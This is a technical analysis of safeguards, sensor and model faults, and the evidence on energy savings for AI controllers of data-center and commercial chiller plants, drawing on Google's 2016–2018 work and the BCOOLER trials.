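Gao and colleagues describe a heartbeat signal that the learned system sends, separately from its actions, to show that it is still in contact. New actions arrive only every five minutes, so a plant that relied on them to test the connection would have to wait longer than that to tell that one was missing. If a heartbeat were sent every ten seconds, the plant could detect a failure after three missed signals, or half a minute. If no heartbeat arrives for longer than a set time, the plant's controller returns to the default rules and may also disable the AI mode. Disabling it prevents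 an unreliable connection from switching control back and forth every few minutes.

A heartbeat shows only that messages are getting through. The cloud software could keep sending heartbeats while working from hour-old sensor readings, and its commands might all still be within their permitted ranges. To catch this, the plant would also have to check the age of the data behind each command.

The patent application includes a test for instability, another fault that range limits miss. The plant's controller calculates how fast a setting has been changing, or the variance of its recent values, and treats the learned system as unstable if the result is above a threshold. For example, if a setpoint may range from 40 to 52°F, the sequence 42, 48, 42, 48°F is within limits, but its variance is 9, compared with about 0.06 for 44, 44.5, 44, 44.5°F. With a variance threshold of 4, the controller would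 stop the first sequence and allow the second. It might also stop a justified change, such as a switch to free cooling, so each setting needs a threshold that suits the plant.

The controller in this design also checks the plant's condition. If a sensor reading is outside its acceptable range or equipment has failed, the controller returns to the default rules even when the proposed settings look harmless. The learned controller therefore loses control in unusual conditions, which is reasonable because its models have little data about them.

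### Human override and the official advice

Google's operators could leave AI control at any time, and their commands took priority over the controller's. These safeguards protected the plant only if someone noticed a problem soon enough. Once operators no longer approved each action, they had to spot a bad one among 288 a day or notice its effects on the plant.

Official guidance published in December 2025 is more cautious about this arrangement. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) wrote with seven partner agencies, advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also favors systems in which the plant sends data out without giving outside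 software lasting access. Google's controller, by contrast, acted without approval and sent commands in from the cloud.

The same guidance calls for mechanisms that return control to conventional automation or to people, and for thresholds that trigger the return. The 2018 design had the mechanisms, and its automatic failover implies some threshold. The guidance also covers dams and water treatment works, where a wrong command can injure people. Operators of a cooling plant usually have more time to respond, because large volumes of water warm slowly. This makes direct control easier to justify there, provided the backup works without waiting for someone to notice the problem.

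### BCOOLER's switch

At the two commercial sites, Trane's rule-based controller, the SOO, had full control by default. Luo and colleagues explain that when BCOOLER was ready, it started sending recommendations, but the plant ignored them until a BMS operator turned on a switch. The staff could therefore look at BCOOLER's choices before any equipment acted on them.

Even with the switch on, the BMS ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it to the equipment. Luo and colleagues don't list these checks or say how often they changed an action.

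Altering an action keeps BCOOLER in control when only one value is unacceptable. But BCOOLER checks its twelve values as a combination, and changing one afterwards can produce a combination it would have excluded. For example, if a site requires at least as many condenser-water pumps as cooling towers and BCOOLER chooses two of each, the BMS would break the rule by adding a third tower. The BMS therefore has to check the whole action again after changing part of it. Rejecting the whole action and using the default rules, as in the patent application, avoids this problem but interrupts AI control more often.

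When the BMS alters BCOOLER's requests, it also affects what BCOOLER learns. Luo and colleagues treat the BMS as part of the environment, so if it always raised a requested 42°F to 44°F, the networks would learn the effect of a 42°F request. This works as long as the BMS responds consistently. During the live experiment, however, engineers made several changes to the software that turned BCOOLER's actions into equipment commands. After such a change, some older records may no longer have matched how the plant responded.

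Control returned to the SOO automatically in two situations:

- BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount.
- BCOOLER produced no action, because of a software bug or because the limits conflicted.

The BCOOLER team and Trane could also each stop the controller manually. After a manual stop, Trane had to turn the switch back on before BCOOLER could resume. This is a good arrangement because an unnecessary stop wastes some energy, while a mistaken restart could leave a building without cooling. Luo and colleagues don't say whether BCOOLER could resume without Trane after an automatic reversion.

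The tolerances were not published either, but some tolerance was necessary. With a safety margin of one standard deviation, a controller that always worked at the edge of a limit could break it dozens of times a day, mostly by small amounts. If every violation had ended AI control, BCOOLER would have had little time to run the plant.

### One reversion, minute by minute

In this invented example, the water going to the building must stay at or below 45°F, with a tolerance of 1°F. Two of the plant's three chillers are running.

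| Time | Water temperature | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 44.4°F | BCOOLER reads the sensors and starts scoring candidate actions. |
| 14:01 | 44.4°F | It sends an action with a predicted maximum of 44.8°F, including the margin. The BMS finds nothing wrong and passes it on. |
| 14:03 | 44.5°F | An electrical fault shuts down one of the running chillers. |
| 14:05 | 46.2°F | The new reading is 1.2°F above the limit. AI control ends and the SOO takes over. |
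| 14:06 | 46.8°F | The SOO tells the third chiller to start. |
| 14:12 | 48.5°F | The third chiller is producing enough cold water to stop the rise. |
| 14:30 | 45.0°F | The water is back at its limit. |

BCOOLER's command was acceptable, and the check at the BMS worked. The violation came from a fault that neither could predict. Reverting to the SOO was still sensible, because engineers wrote its response to a failed chiller in advance and can inspect it. But reverting alone did not cool the water, and the temperature rose another 2.3°F after the SOO took over.

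It is less clear from the published algorithm what would happen after a smaller violation. If the water reached 45.4°F, which is within the tolerance, it couldn't cool by 0.4°F at once, so accurate networks would predict a violation for every candidate action. BCOOLER would then have no action to send, and control would return to the SOO despite the tolerance. Small violations would often have ended AI control this way unless the software had an exception for this case or prediction errors let some candidates pass the check.

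### Slow effects and late detection

Checks on a command can't fully account for its later effects. The local checks in the patent application compare settings and current readings with fixed ranges, so they could allow a command to turn off a chiller that the building will need an hour later. For these effects, DeepMind's controllers relied on their predictions and, in BCOOLER's case, on the hand-written rules for the number of chillers. Limiting how fast a setting may change also helps, because it restricts how much conditions in the plant can change before the next reading.

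Monitoring covers effects that the predictions miss, but it responds only after a reading has crossed a limit. If the reading keeps rising at a steady rate until the backup takes effect, its peak is roughly

$$\text{peak} \approx u + \tau + r\,(d + b)$$

where *u* is the limit, τ is the tolerance, *r* is the rate of rise, *d* is the delay before the software detects the violation, and *b* is the time the backup needs to stop the rise. With a limit of 45°F, a tolerance of 1°F, a rise of 0.3°F per minute, a detection delay of 5 minutes and a backup that needs 7 minutes, the water peaks at about 49.6°F. That is acceptable if the equipment can take 52°F water, but not if trouble starts at 48°F.

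The written limit therefore has to be well inside the point where damage begins. The narrower operating range in Google's data centers would have provided some of this margin, and the tolerance for small violations at the BCOOLER sites suggests that the observation limits there had some too. Relaxing a limit to save energy uses up part of the margin, and the formula gives a rough estimate of how much engineers can spare.

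### Faults that several layers share

Two checks are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each misses 1 percent of bad commands. If the misses are independent, only 0.01 percent of bad commands, or 1 in 10,000, get past both. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with a factor β, the fraction of each check's failures that also affect the other:

$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

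With *p* at 1 percent, about 1 bad command in 900 gets past both checks if β is 0.1, and about 1 in 200 if β is 0.5. A third check with the same weakness would make little difference.

The same wrong limit could make both checks fail. Google's operators defined the cloud list, and Gamble and Gao call the local list the system's own but don't say who wrote it. If engineers copied both lists from a document that gave a chiller limit as 52°F instead of 50°F, neither check would catch the error. Monitoring might also miss it, because it could be using the same wrong number. The lists are a better cross-check if different people write them and the local list is based on the equipment makers' limits rather than on the cloud list.

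A bad sensor can defeat even more layers. At the BCOOLER sites, one main sensor on the supply water showed whether the temperature limits had been broken. If it read too low, the check for violations and the networks' predictions would share the same error. Reverting to the SOO would not necessarily help, since it gets its readings from the same BMS. The range check in the patent application would catch a reading of 0°F or 200°F, but it would accept 44°F when the water was at 46°F.

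An independent measurement is the best way to address this. Each chiller has its own sensor for outgoing water, and software can raise an alarm if that sensor's reading differs from the main sensor's for too long. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend that staff use alternative sensors to check what an AI system reports. *Data Center Controls Reliability* (Stein and Gill, 2018) includes requirements for redundant sensors among the five main areas of reliable control design.

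The learned and rule-based controllers also share the BMS and its wiring, so switching controllers does not help if the BMS stops sending commands. Stein and Gill, who design such systems, write that in their experience poor controls cause more major data center cooling failures than faulty mechanical equipment does. They advise that losing a single controller should never stop the cooling, which may require a spare central controller or machines that can keep running safely on their own. They also warn that spare controllers can make a system less reliable by adding complexity and parts that can fail. The same is true of failover software, which could fail to act when needed or take control away for no reason.

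### When the backup breaks the limits too

Rule-based control doesn't guarantee that readings stay within their limits. In one of the live experiments, BCOOLER satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to that of the SOO, the rule-based controller. When a limit is too tight for both controllers, reverting to the SOO may not end the violation, and BCOOLER will break the same limit again when it resumes control. People need to investigate the cause of each reversion so that they can correct the limit or the plant.

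The SOO may also take over a plant in a state that its own rules would never have produced. Engineers probably tested it from ordinary conditions, whereas BCOOLER might hand over the plant with unusually warm water and a different number of pumps running. Smooth transfer and a narrow operating range both reduce this risk, and practice shows whether they are enough.

The BCOOLER trials provided that practice as a side effect. The team alternated the two controllers from day to day to compare them, so the SOO took over dozens of times in three months under planned conditions, and the staff could see that the switch worked. A permanent system might run for a year without a handover, which would leave the switch untested. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Plant managers can reduce both risks by returning to rule-based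 control on a schedule, including on some hot afternoons, when a real failure would be hardest to handle.

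## Faulty sensors and models that ignored their own actions

Most of BCOOLER's safeguards, from the constraint test to the trigger for reversion, depend on sensor readings or on networks that predict them. The BCOOLER team found that some sensors were stuck or out of calibration, and that early versions of the networks made accurate predictions without taking the controller's actions into account.

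### Accurate predictions that were useless for control

Luo and colleagues found that a network's prediction often stayed the same when they changed the action in its input, because the network was relying entirely on the sensor readings.

Such a network predicts the same water temperature for all 100,000 candidate actions. If that temperature is within the limit, they all pass the constraint test, including those that would warm the water by several degrees. If it is above the limit, they all fail and control returns to the rule-based controller. The energy predictions are also the same for every candidate, so the final choice is arbitrary.

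These networks still scored well in training because their data came from the rule-based controller, which rarely varied some settings. Suppose a chiller's setpoint is 42°F in 99 percent of the records and 44°F in the rest, and the network's typical error from other causes is 0.5°F. If ignoring the setpoint makes the prediction wrong by about 2°F in the rare records, the overall root-mean-square error rises only from 0.50 to 0.54°F. But BCOOLER would constantly have to compare 42°F with 44°F, and the network would predict the same result for both.

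A setting that does vary can cause the same problem if it always varies together with something else. In this invented example, a plant uses 0.5 kW for each ton of cooling and 50 kW for each condenser-water pump, and the rules run one pump for every 200 tons. Three formulas fit the records for 200, 400 and 600 tons perfectly:

| Formula | 400 tons, two pumps | 400 tons, three pumps |
|---|---|---|
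| 0.5 kW per ton plus 50 kW per pump (correct) | 300 kW | 350 kW |
| 0.75 kW per ton, nothing for pumps | 300 kW | 300 kW |
| 1 kW per ton minus 50 kW per pump | 300 kW | 250 kW |

The second formula assumes that pumps use no energy, and the third would lead BCOOLER to run as many as it could. More data recorded under the same control rules would not help, because all three formulas would fit it equally well. Gao warned in 2014 that models with different parameters can be equally accurate, and left it to analysts and operators to judge the predictions sensibly.

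Other researchers have found both kinds of error in models of buildings. In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022), Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues trained a standard network on data from a real three-zone building. Its average error over three days was 1.27°C, compared with 1.79°C for a simple physical model. But it predicted almost the same temperatures whether its input showed heating, cooling or neither. The researchers suspect that it had learned how the building behaves under control, because every controller in the records had tried to keep the rooms comfortable. When they penalized physically wrong responses during training, the responses became smaller, but just as many had the wrong sign.

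Wang (2026), in *ThermoForce*, measured the true effect of thermostat changes by comparing pairs of simulations that differed only in their thermostat schedules. In a hot climate, a model fitted to ordinary operating records forecast temperatures poorly and got the direction of the effect right only 1 percent of the time, so it almost always predicted that cooling would warm the room. In a cold climate, the same type of model made the most accurate temperature forecasts of any model tested, but its errors in predicting the effect of a change were nearly twice those of Wang's own model, which learned from deliberate changes to the controls.

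### Testing the response to a single change

Prediction error didn't reveal the problem, so the BCOOLER team built tests that did. In each test, they took a recorded state of the plant, changed only one part of the action, and compared the change in the prediction with the change that engineers expected. In one test, they moved the chillers' setpoint up or down by 0.5°F from 42°F and checked how the predicted energy use responded. Gao had also varied one input at a time in 2014, to plot its effect on PUE.

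The expected changes came from cooling experts and from past data. To find the effect of running a second chiller, for example, the team compared records with similar loads and weather. They eventually had a few dozen such relationships. Past data contains nothing to compare for settings that the rules never varied, so those expected changes have to come mainly from expert knowledge.

The software generated too many individual tests for people to inspect, so the team combined them into one score:

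$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{mean}_{r}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{d}\frac{|\text{pred}_{d,r}-\text{actual}_{d,r}|}{\text{norm}_r}\right]$$

Here *r* is a relationship, such as the effect of the chiller setpoint on energy use, and *d* is a recorded state. The term *pred* is the predicted change, and *actual* is the expected change. Dividing by *norm* puts temperatures, flows and energy on a common scale. For most relationships, *norm* was the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy, the team chose a constant by hand, because most of the variation in energy use came from the weather.

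Lower scores are better. Suppose engineers expect a higher setpoint to save 6 kW, and the error is divided by a norm of 8 kW. A model that predicts a saving of 4 kW scores 0.25 on this test, and a model that ignores the setpoint predicts no saving and scores 0.75. The overall score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

This was a much better criterion than prediction error, but an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose one model scores 0.2 on 29 relationships and 1.0 on the last because it ignores the condenser-water pumps. Its average is about 0.23, so it beats a model that scores 0.25 on all 30. Also requiring an acceptable score on each relationship that affects a limit would be safer. Luo and colleagues don't mention such a requirement.

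### Fewer inputs and less data

The first fix was to give the networks fewer inputs. The plant supplied 176 measurements, many of which allowed a network to predict the result without using the action. For example, if the water flow rarely changes, the current flow predicts the next reading so well that a network gains little accuracy from the flow setpoint.

For each group of predictions, the team started with the few actions that directly affected the result. They then added a few sensor readings that were useful for prediction and unlikely to be confused with the effect of an action. In total, they kept 50 of the 176 measurements. They also divided the network into parts with separate inputs, because a flow prediction may need only the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, while an energy prediction needs almost every action.

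The divided network's predictions matched the expected changes much better. Its ordinary prediction error sometimes increased, which the team accepted in exchange for a better response to actions. That tradeoff makes sense for ranking actions by energy use, but the constraint test also needs an accurate prediction of the temperature itself. Luo and colleagues don't say whether the error increased for the readings that have limits.

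Even the divided network failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. The team then trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, discarding about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller. Luo and colleagues think the discarded data was unhelpful because the pumps always varied together with other quantities, as in the invented example above.

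An experiment on the server floor of a Google data center supports this choice. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, trained three versions of a linear model that controlled fans and water valves, and ran each version for about a day:

| Training data | Cost of fan power and water, compared with the first version |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random changes within a safe range | – |
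| A week of records from the existing controllers | 3 to 12 percent higher |
| 3 hours under a learned controller that did not explore | 18 to 31 percent higher |

The ranges cover four combinations of server load and water temperature, and the order was the same in all four. Three hours of deliberate changes were therefore more useful than a week of ordinary data. The existing controllers kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water's temperature, so a model could learn that offset instead of the effect of the fans and valves.

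The third version shows that data from a learned controller is not automatically better. A learned controller can also repeat a narrow set of actions if it doesn't explore. About 5 percent of BCOOLER's decisions were exploratory, and they probably mattered for this reason, although nobody tested BCOOLER without them.

Training only on BCOOLER's data also left the networks with less to learn from. BCOOLER ran the plant on alternate days, so it produced about 4,300 examples a month, all from the season of the trial. The discarded records covered a longer period and may have included hotter weather. The spread of the ensemble's predictions should widen in unfamiliar conditions, but it is an imperfect warning. The first networks presumably learned from the rule-based controller's records, since BCOOLER had not yet produced any, but Luo and colleagues don't describe the switch to BCOOLER's data.

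### Missing, stuck and implausible readings

The team examined the first site's data with Trane and the facility manager and found gaps, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors whose units didn't match those used in the limits. They recalculated some of the bad values or inferred them from other measurements, and removed the rest from the training data. They also made a checklist, which sped up the work at the second site.

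Impossible values are the easiest of these to catch, because a simple range check will reject a chilled-water temperature of 150°F. The same check can miss wrong units, because the resulting numbers may be believable. In Gao's 2014 work, some natural gas meters sent one pulse per 1,000 cubic feet, while others sent one per 100 cubic feet or one per cubic foot. Operators noticed the confusion because the measured PUE was 0.02 to 0.1 above the model's prediction whenever the site used gas.

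A stuck sensor can do more harm. If the supply-water sensor sticks at 44°F, it will hide any violation of a 45°F limit. Networks trained on its readings will also learn that no action affects the water temperature, which is the fault the team was trying to remove. Software can look for a reading that stays exactly the same while the equipment around it changes, though Luo and colleagues don't say how they found their stuck sensors.

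Similar faults appeared while BCOOLER was running the plant, and automatic checks caught many of them. If a reading was missing from the current five-minute window, the software could use an earlier one within a set look-back period. The patent by Evans and colleagues suggests replacing missing values with the average for that setting. For a live temperature, the latest reading is usually better. If the water is normally at 43°F but was at 44.8°F ten minutes ago, the average would hide how close it is to the limit. The ten-minute-old reading can also mislead, because if the water has since warmed by 0.1°F per minute, it is now at 45.8°F. The look-back period therefore has to be short for readings that change quickly. Its length at the two sites was not published.

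The team found other faults only by watching BCOOLER closely or because BCOOLER had lost control of the plant. They built tools to trace the causes and worked with Trane and the facility manager to fix the faults.

Where a site has many sensors, software can compare neighboring ones. Lazic and colleagues used the median of each local group, so one failed sensor had little effect. With readings of 70, 71 and 120°F, the median is 71°F. Taking the median of successive readings from a single sensor is less reliable, because it delays the response to real changes. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated a ventilation controller and compared its decisions with those it would have made from the true air quality. The decisions differed 2.6 percent of the time with raw readings and 6.3 percent with the median of the last three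 readings.

### Fouling, drift and recalibration

Accurate records can become misleading as equipment changes. Over months or years, mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchangers and reduce its capacity and efficiency. A network trained mostly on records from a clean chiller may overestimate the performance of a fouled one and allow an action that leaves the water too warm. Cleaning restores the efficiency at once, so the network then underestimates the chiller's performance for a while.

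Temperature sensor readings also drift slowly and then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. Luo and colleagues show this by comparing each chiller's outgoing-water sensor with the sensor in the common supply pipe at times when only that chiller was running. The two readings should be nearly the same, but some pairs differed, and the difference changed abruptly after a recalibration.

Luo and colleagues listed examining and cleaning the data as the remedy for such changes. Daily retraining also helps, but slowly. If BCOOLER has 40 days of its own records when a technician recalibrates a sensor, it needs about 80 days, most of a three-month trial, to collect as many new ones, because it runs only on alternate days. A better approach is to log every recalibration and correct the earlier readings by the size of the jump. Luo and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

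### A 47°F setpoint under a 45°F limit

BCOOLER compensated for a calibration error at one site. The supply water there had to stay at or below 45°F according to the main supply sensor, but each chiller controlled its output with its own sensor. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the supply sensor, so a setpoint of 45°F produced a supply reading of 43°F, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned this offset from the data and set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to 45°F.

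Let *e<sub>c</sub>* be the error of the chiller's sensor and *e<sub>s</sub>* the error of the supply sensor. The chiller adjusts its output until its own sensor matches the setpoint, so

$$\text{true temperature} = \text{setpoint} - e_c$$

$$\text{supply reading} = \text{setpoint} - e_c + e_s$$

BCOOLER can learn the difference between the two errors, which is 2°F, but the readings don't show which sensor is wrong. With the setpoint at 47°F, the possibilities include:

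| Chiller sensor error | Supply sensor error | Supply reading | True water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2°F | None | 45°F | 45°F |
| +1°F | −1°F | 45°F | 46°F |
| None | −2°F | 45°F | 47°F |

If the supply sensor was accurate, BCOOLER was right, because the water met the limit and the chiller avoided 2°F of unnecessary cooling. Luo and colleagues present the case this way.

The last row is an inference from how BCOOLER worked, since Luo and colleagues report no such incident. If the supply sensor had drifted to read 2°F too low, the same decision would have made the water 2°F too warm. BCOOLER's checks would have missed the error because they relied on that sensor and the 47°F setpoint was within its permitted range. Energy use would probably have fallen, so the fault would have looked like an improvement. A controller that kept the chiller at 45°F would have stayed within the limit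 in all three rows.

Sensor drift doesn't always have such a direct effect. In Saad Saoud's simulation, the share of decisions that changed rose to 7 percent at eight times the normal drift, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. That controller only switched extra ventilation on or off, and its sensors drifted randomly in either direction. BCOOLER, by contrast, sometimes held the water right at its temperature limit, where an error in the supply sensor becomes an equal error in the water temperature.

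When two sensors disagree by 2°F, someone should therefore check both against a reference thermometer before the controller relies on the difference. Running the plant's other chillers one at a time can help identify the faulty sensor. If each of them also reads 2°F above the supply sensor, the supply sensor is more likely to be wrong. If only one chiller does, its own sensor is probably wrong.

Correcting the chiller's sensor can then cause another violation. Once that sensor reads accurately, a 47°F setpoint produces 47°F water, but the networks may still predict 45°F from their old records. An accurate supply sensor would reveal the mistake within minutes, but the operators could avoid it by capping the setpoint at 45°F until the networks had learned the new relationship.

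## What the trials measured

Google, DeepMind and Trane reported energy savings from three projects, and each project used a different comparison:

| | Google data center, 2016 | Google data centers, 2018 | BCOOLER, two commercial sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the actions | People | The controller | The controller |
| Compared with | The same site without recommendations | Performance before AI control | The rule-based controller on alternate days |
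| Measure | Cooling energy | kW per ton | Chiller-plant energy |
| Published period | One typical day | About nine months | About three months per site |
| Reported saving | Up to 40% | 12%, rising to about 30% | 9% and 13% |

The smallest savings, from BCOOLER, have the best evidence. BCOOLER alternated with the rule-based controller for months, and the analysis adjusted for weather and load.

### One day in 2016

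Google tested the 2016 recommendations at one live data center. Its announcement includes a graph of PUE over a typical day of testing, marked to show when engineers turned the recommendations on and off. Google describes the 40 percent savings as a maximum in one place ("up to 40 percent") and as a consistent result in another.

Switching between the recommendations and the old settings within a day compares the same machines and nearly the same servers, but the weather can change between the two periods. If the recommendations ran in the evening and the old settings in the afternoon, cooler air would account for part of the difference. Google didn't publish the number of test days, the outdoor conditions or the spread of the results.

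According to the announcement, a 40 percent cut in cooling energy reduced the site's PUE overhead by 15 percent, so cooling made up about 37.5 percent of that overhead. The rest included electrical losses, which the recommendations didn't affect. At a PUE of 1.12, the average for Google's data centers that year, a 15 percent cut in overhead would lower PUE by 0.018, to about 1.10, and reduce the data center's total electricity use by about 1.6 percent.

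### What a historical baseline mixes together

For the 2018 controller, Gamble and Gao used kW per ton, which is a better measure of cooling than PUE. PUE can improve just because the servers get busier. In 2015, for example, Google reported a quarterly PUE of 1.24 at one lightly loaded site and expected the figure to fall as the server load grew.

Gamble and Gao compared the plants' performance under the controller with their performance before AI control, which doesn't isolate the controller's effect from other changes over the same period. The weather may have been cooler, technicians may have cleaned the chillers, or the servers may have produced a different amount of heat.

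Weather alone can change a plant's average efficiency. A hypothetical plant uses 0.3 kW per ton in cool weather and 0.8 in warm weather. In the baseline year, 40 percent of its cooling takes place in cool weather, so its average is 0.60. The next year, that share rises to 50 percent and the average falls to 0.55, an 8 percent improvement with the same controller and settings. Gamble and Gao don't mention any adjustment for weather or load.

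It is also unclear whether the baseline included the period when people followed the 2016 recommendations. If it did, the 30 percent saving is on top of an already improved plant; otherwise, some of it may come from practices the operators had learned before the controller took over.

The rise from 12 to about 30 percent is harder to interpret than it looks, because the published line is a trailing twelve-month average and direct control was less than a year old. There are at least two ways to read it:

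- The average may include only months under direct control. In that case the latest months were much better than 30 percent. For example, if the average was 28 percent after eight months and 30 percent after nine, the ninth month alone reached 46 percent.
- The average may also include earlier months. A controller that always saved 30 percent would then appear to improve as its own months replaced the older ones. With five such months out of twelve, the line would be at 12.5 percent.

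Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data. The season is another possible cause, since their graph runs from September through the winter. They quote the operator Dan Fuenffinger, who was impressed that the system learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal.

The controller probably contributed to the savings, since a 30 percent improvement is large for weather and maintenance alone to explain, and it came from several data centers. But the evidence doesn't support a precise figure for how much it contributed.

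### Alternate days at two commercial sites

Luo and colleagues had BCOOLER and the rule-based controller, the SOO, run each of two cooling plants on alternate days. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a mixed-use building with shops and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months.

Alternating by day means both controllers run in similar weather. It also balances the days of the week, because a week has an odd number of days. If BCOOLER runs the plant on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday in one week, it runs it on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday in the next.

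Each controller started with the plant as the other had left it, so Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours of data after each handover. This left 22 hours a day, or roughly 1,000 hours per controller at each site. Two hours is long enough for water temperatures and flows to settle, but the concrete and furniture in a large building can hold heat for longer, so a small effect may carry over. For instance, if BCOOLER let a building get slightly warmer, the SOO would have to remove that heat the next day.

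They then sorted the remaining hours into bands of outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers only within the same band, and averaged the differences according to the time spent in each band. Here is an invented case with two bands:

| | Cool, low load | Warm, high load | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOO | 200 kW for 400 hours | 500 kW for 600 hours | 380 kW |
| BCOOLER | 170 kW for 600 hours | 475 kW for 400 hours | 292 kW |
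| Saving | 15% | 5% | 23% |

The simple average gives a saving of 23 percent, which is more than BCOOLER saved in either band, because BCOOLER happened to run during more of the cool hours. Each band covers half of the total time, so the matched saving is the average of 15 and 5 percent, or 10 percent.

Even the matched figure depends on whether the analysis averages percentages or kilowatts. Averaging kilowatts gives 350 kW for the SOO and 322.5 kW for BCOOLER, a saving of about 8 percent. Luo and colleagues don't specify which they averaged. BCOOLER's percentage savings were larger at low load, when the plant uses less energy, so if they averaged percentages, the plants' total energy use probably fell by somewhat less than 9 and 13 percent.

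The bands also have a weakness because the controller can influence the load. When warmer water absorbs less heat from the building, the measured load falls, and the hour may be counted in a lower band. The effect is probably small as long as the water stays within its limits.

Rawat assigns the 9 percent to the university and the 13 percent to the mixed-use building, based only on the order in which Luo and colleagues list the sites and savings. The difference between the two may be due to chance. Luo and colleagues published no margins of error, and neighboring days can differ a lot. If the measured saving varied between pairs of days with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, then with 45 pairs each site's average would be uncertain by about 4 points in either direction, as large as the gap between the sites.

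Engineers tuned the SOO while preparing the plants for the trials, so BCOOLER was compared with a stronger baseline than the average plant would provide. Luo and colleagues reasonably expect larger savings in other buildings, but an owner could get part of those savings just by tuning the SOO.

BCOOLER's objective covered only the chiller plant. Warmer chilled water saves compressor power, but the fans that blow air over the cooling coils may then use more power. If they did, the building as a whole saved less energy than the plant.

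### Cool weather, low load and the passing months

BCOOLER saved the most energy when the weather was cool and the load was low. It saved less in hot weather and at high load, but still did better than the SOO. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment running near its maximum leaves the controller fewer choices. If a plant needs every chiller and tower on a hot afternoon, choosing machines differently can save little.

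The savings were therefore smallest when a plant used the most electricity and put the most strain on the grid. An owner who pays extra for peak power would save less than the average on that part of the bill.

Luo and colleagues say the trials took place in the season between warmer and cooler weather, and argue that the variety of conditions makes the results more likely to hold all year. Their chart of savings by temperature and load covers July 19 to November 1, 2021. This gives their argument some support because it includes the second half of summer, but it leaves out winter and spring. In winter a plant may rely on free cooling, and BCOOLER's compressor savings would then disappear.

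At one site, Luo and colleagues also plotted the cumulative savings, which grew during the trial except for a pause in August. They offer three possible reasons: more training data, software fixes, and fall weather that left more room for improvement. The trial doesn't show how much each contributed, because all three changed together. The same reasons could explain the rising line in the 2018 announcement, where Gamble and Gao mention only the additional training data.

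### How often readings broke their limits

Energy savings mean little if a controller achieves them by breaking limits, because a controller that lets the water run too warm more often than another will usually use less power.

For one of the two experiments, Luo and colleagues charted how often each controller satisfied each observation constraint. They found that BCOOLER satisfied the constraints most of the time, about as often as the SOO did. Both controllers violated some constraints, partly because some limits were too tight. Luo and colleagues give no percentages in the text and report no corresponding result for the other experiment.

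BCOOLER's rate of violations was similar to that of the SOO, which had already been running the building. This is moderately good evidence that BCOOLER did not make conditions much worse. It supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's introduction, which describes savings of 9 to 13 percent "while satisfying system constraints" without the qualification "most of the time".

A rate also leaves out the size and length of the violations. BCOOLER made about 13,000 decisions over 45 days of control. If a reading met its limit 98 percent of the time, it was outside the limit for nearly 22 hours in total. Those hours could be hundreds of brief violations of 0.2°F, or a few hot afternoons when the water was 3°F too warm. The rate would be the same in both cases, though the building's occupants would notice only the warm afternoons.

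Reversions make the comparison harder to interpret. If the water is over its limit for an hour and control reverts to the SOO after ten minutes, ten minutes of violation count against BCOOLER and fifty against the SOO. If the analysis excludes the two hours after every handover, those fifty minutes are not counted. Luo and colleagues describe the two-hour rule for the energy comparison, but it is unclear whether they also applied it to the limits or to unplanned reversions. BCOOLER's violation rate could look better than it was, because the SOO took over when things went badly.

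Some limits also changed during the trial, so an average over the whole period can combine violations of the original limit with compliance under a relaxed one.

Luo and colleagues write that the occupants' comfort stayed the same because BCOOLER respected the managers' constraints. They infer this from readings at the plant and report no room temperatures, complaints or surveys, so the results would not show whether part of the building became stuffy on days when BCOOLER was in control.

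There is even less evidence about the 2018 controller. Gamble and Gao write that it operated "safely and dependably", but they give no rate of violations for it or for the rules it replaced.

### Missing tests and counts

Nobody has published an ablation test of any single safety mechanism in these systems. This would involve removing or changing one mechanism and comparing the results, for example by running BCOOLER with and without the margin for uncertainty. Luo and colleagues explain that an ablation would have required running two versions side by side long enough to cover a range of conditions, which wasn't feasible during the trials.

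They are right about the time. Assuming, as before, a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between pairs of days, detecting a 2-point difference in energy use with the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power would take about 440 pairs, or nearly two and a half years. A test of the uncertainty margin could be shorter if it counted small violations, which happen more often. But running the controller without the margin might overheat an occupied building, so it would be better to start with a simulator or recorded data.

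The number of reversions would have been much easier to publish, since the software must record each one. Readers could then tell how much of the time BCOOLER ran the plant. If BCOOLER saves 13 percent while in control but loses control for 30 percent of its days, the owner saves only about 9 percent overall. The reasons for the reversions would be just as useful, because a software bug, a conflict between limits and an overheated building need different fixes.

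There are no incident reports either, for the data centers or the commercial sites. It would be wrong to conclude that nothing serious happened, and the BCOOLER trials were in any case too short to establish that serious failures are rare. The two trials together include about 90 days of BCOOLER control. When no failures occur in *n* days, a standard approximation puts the upper end of the 95 percent confidence range at

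$$\frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{90} \approx 3.3\% \text{ per day}$$

or about one failure a month. So even a perfect record in both trials would not rule out a monthly failure. Google's data centers have probably accumulated far more days of operation, and their records would be much more informative on this point.

### Google's later accounts

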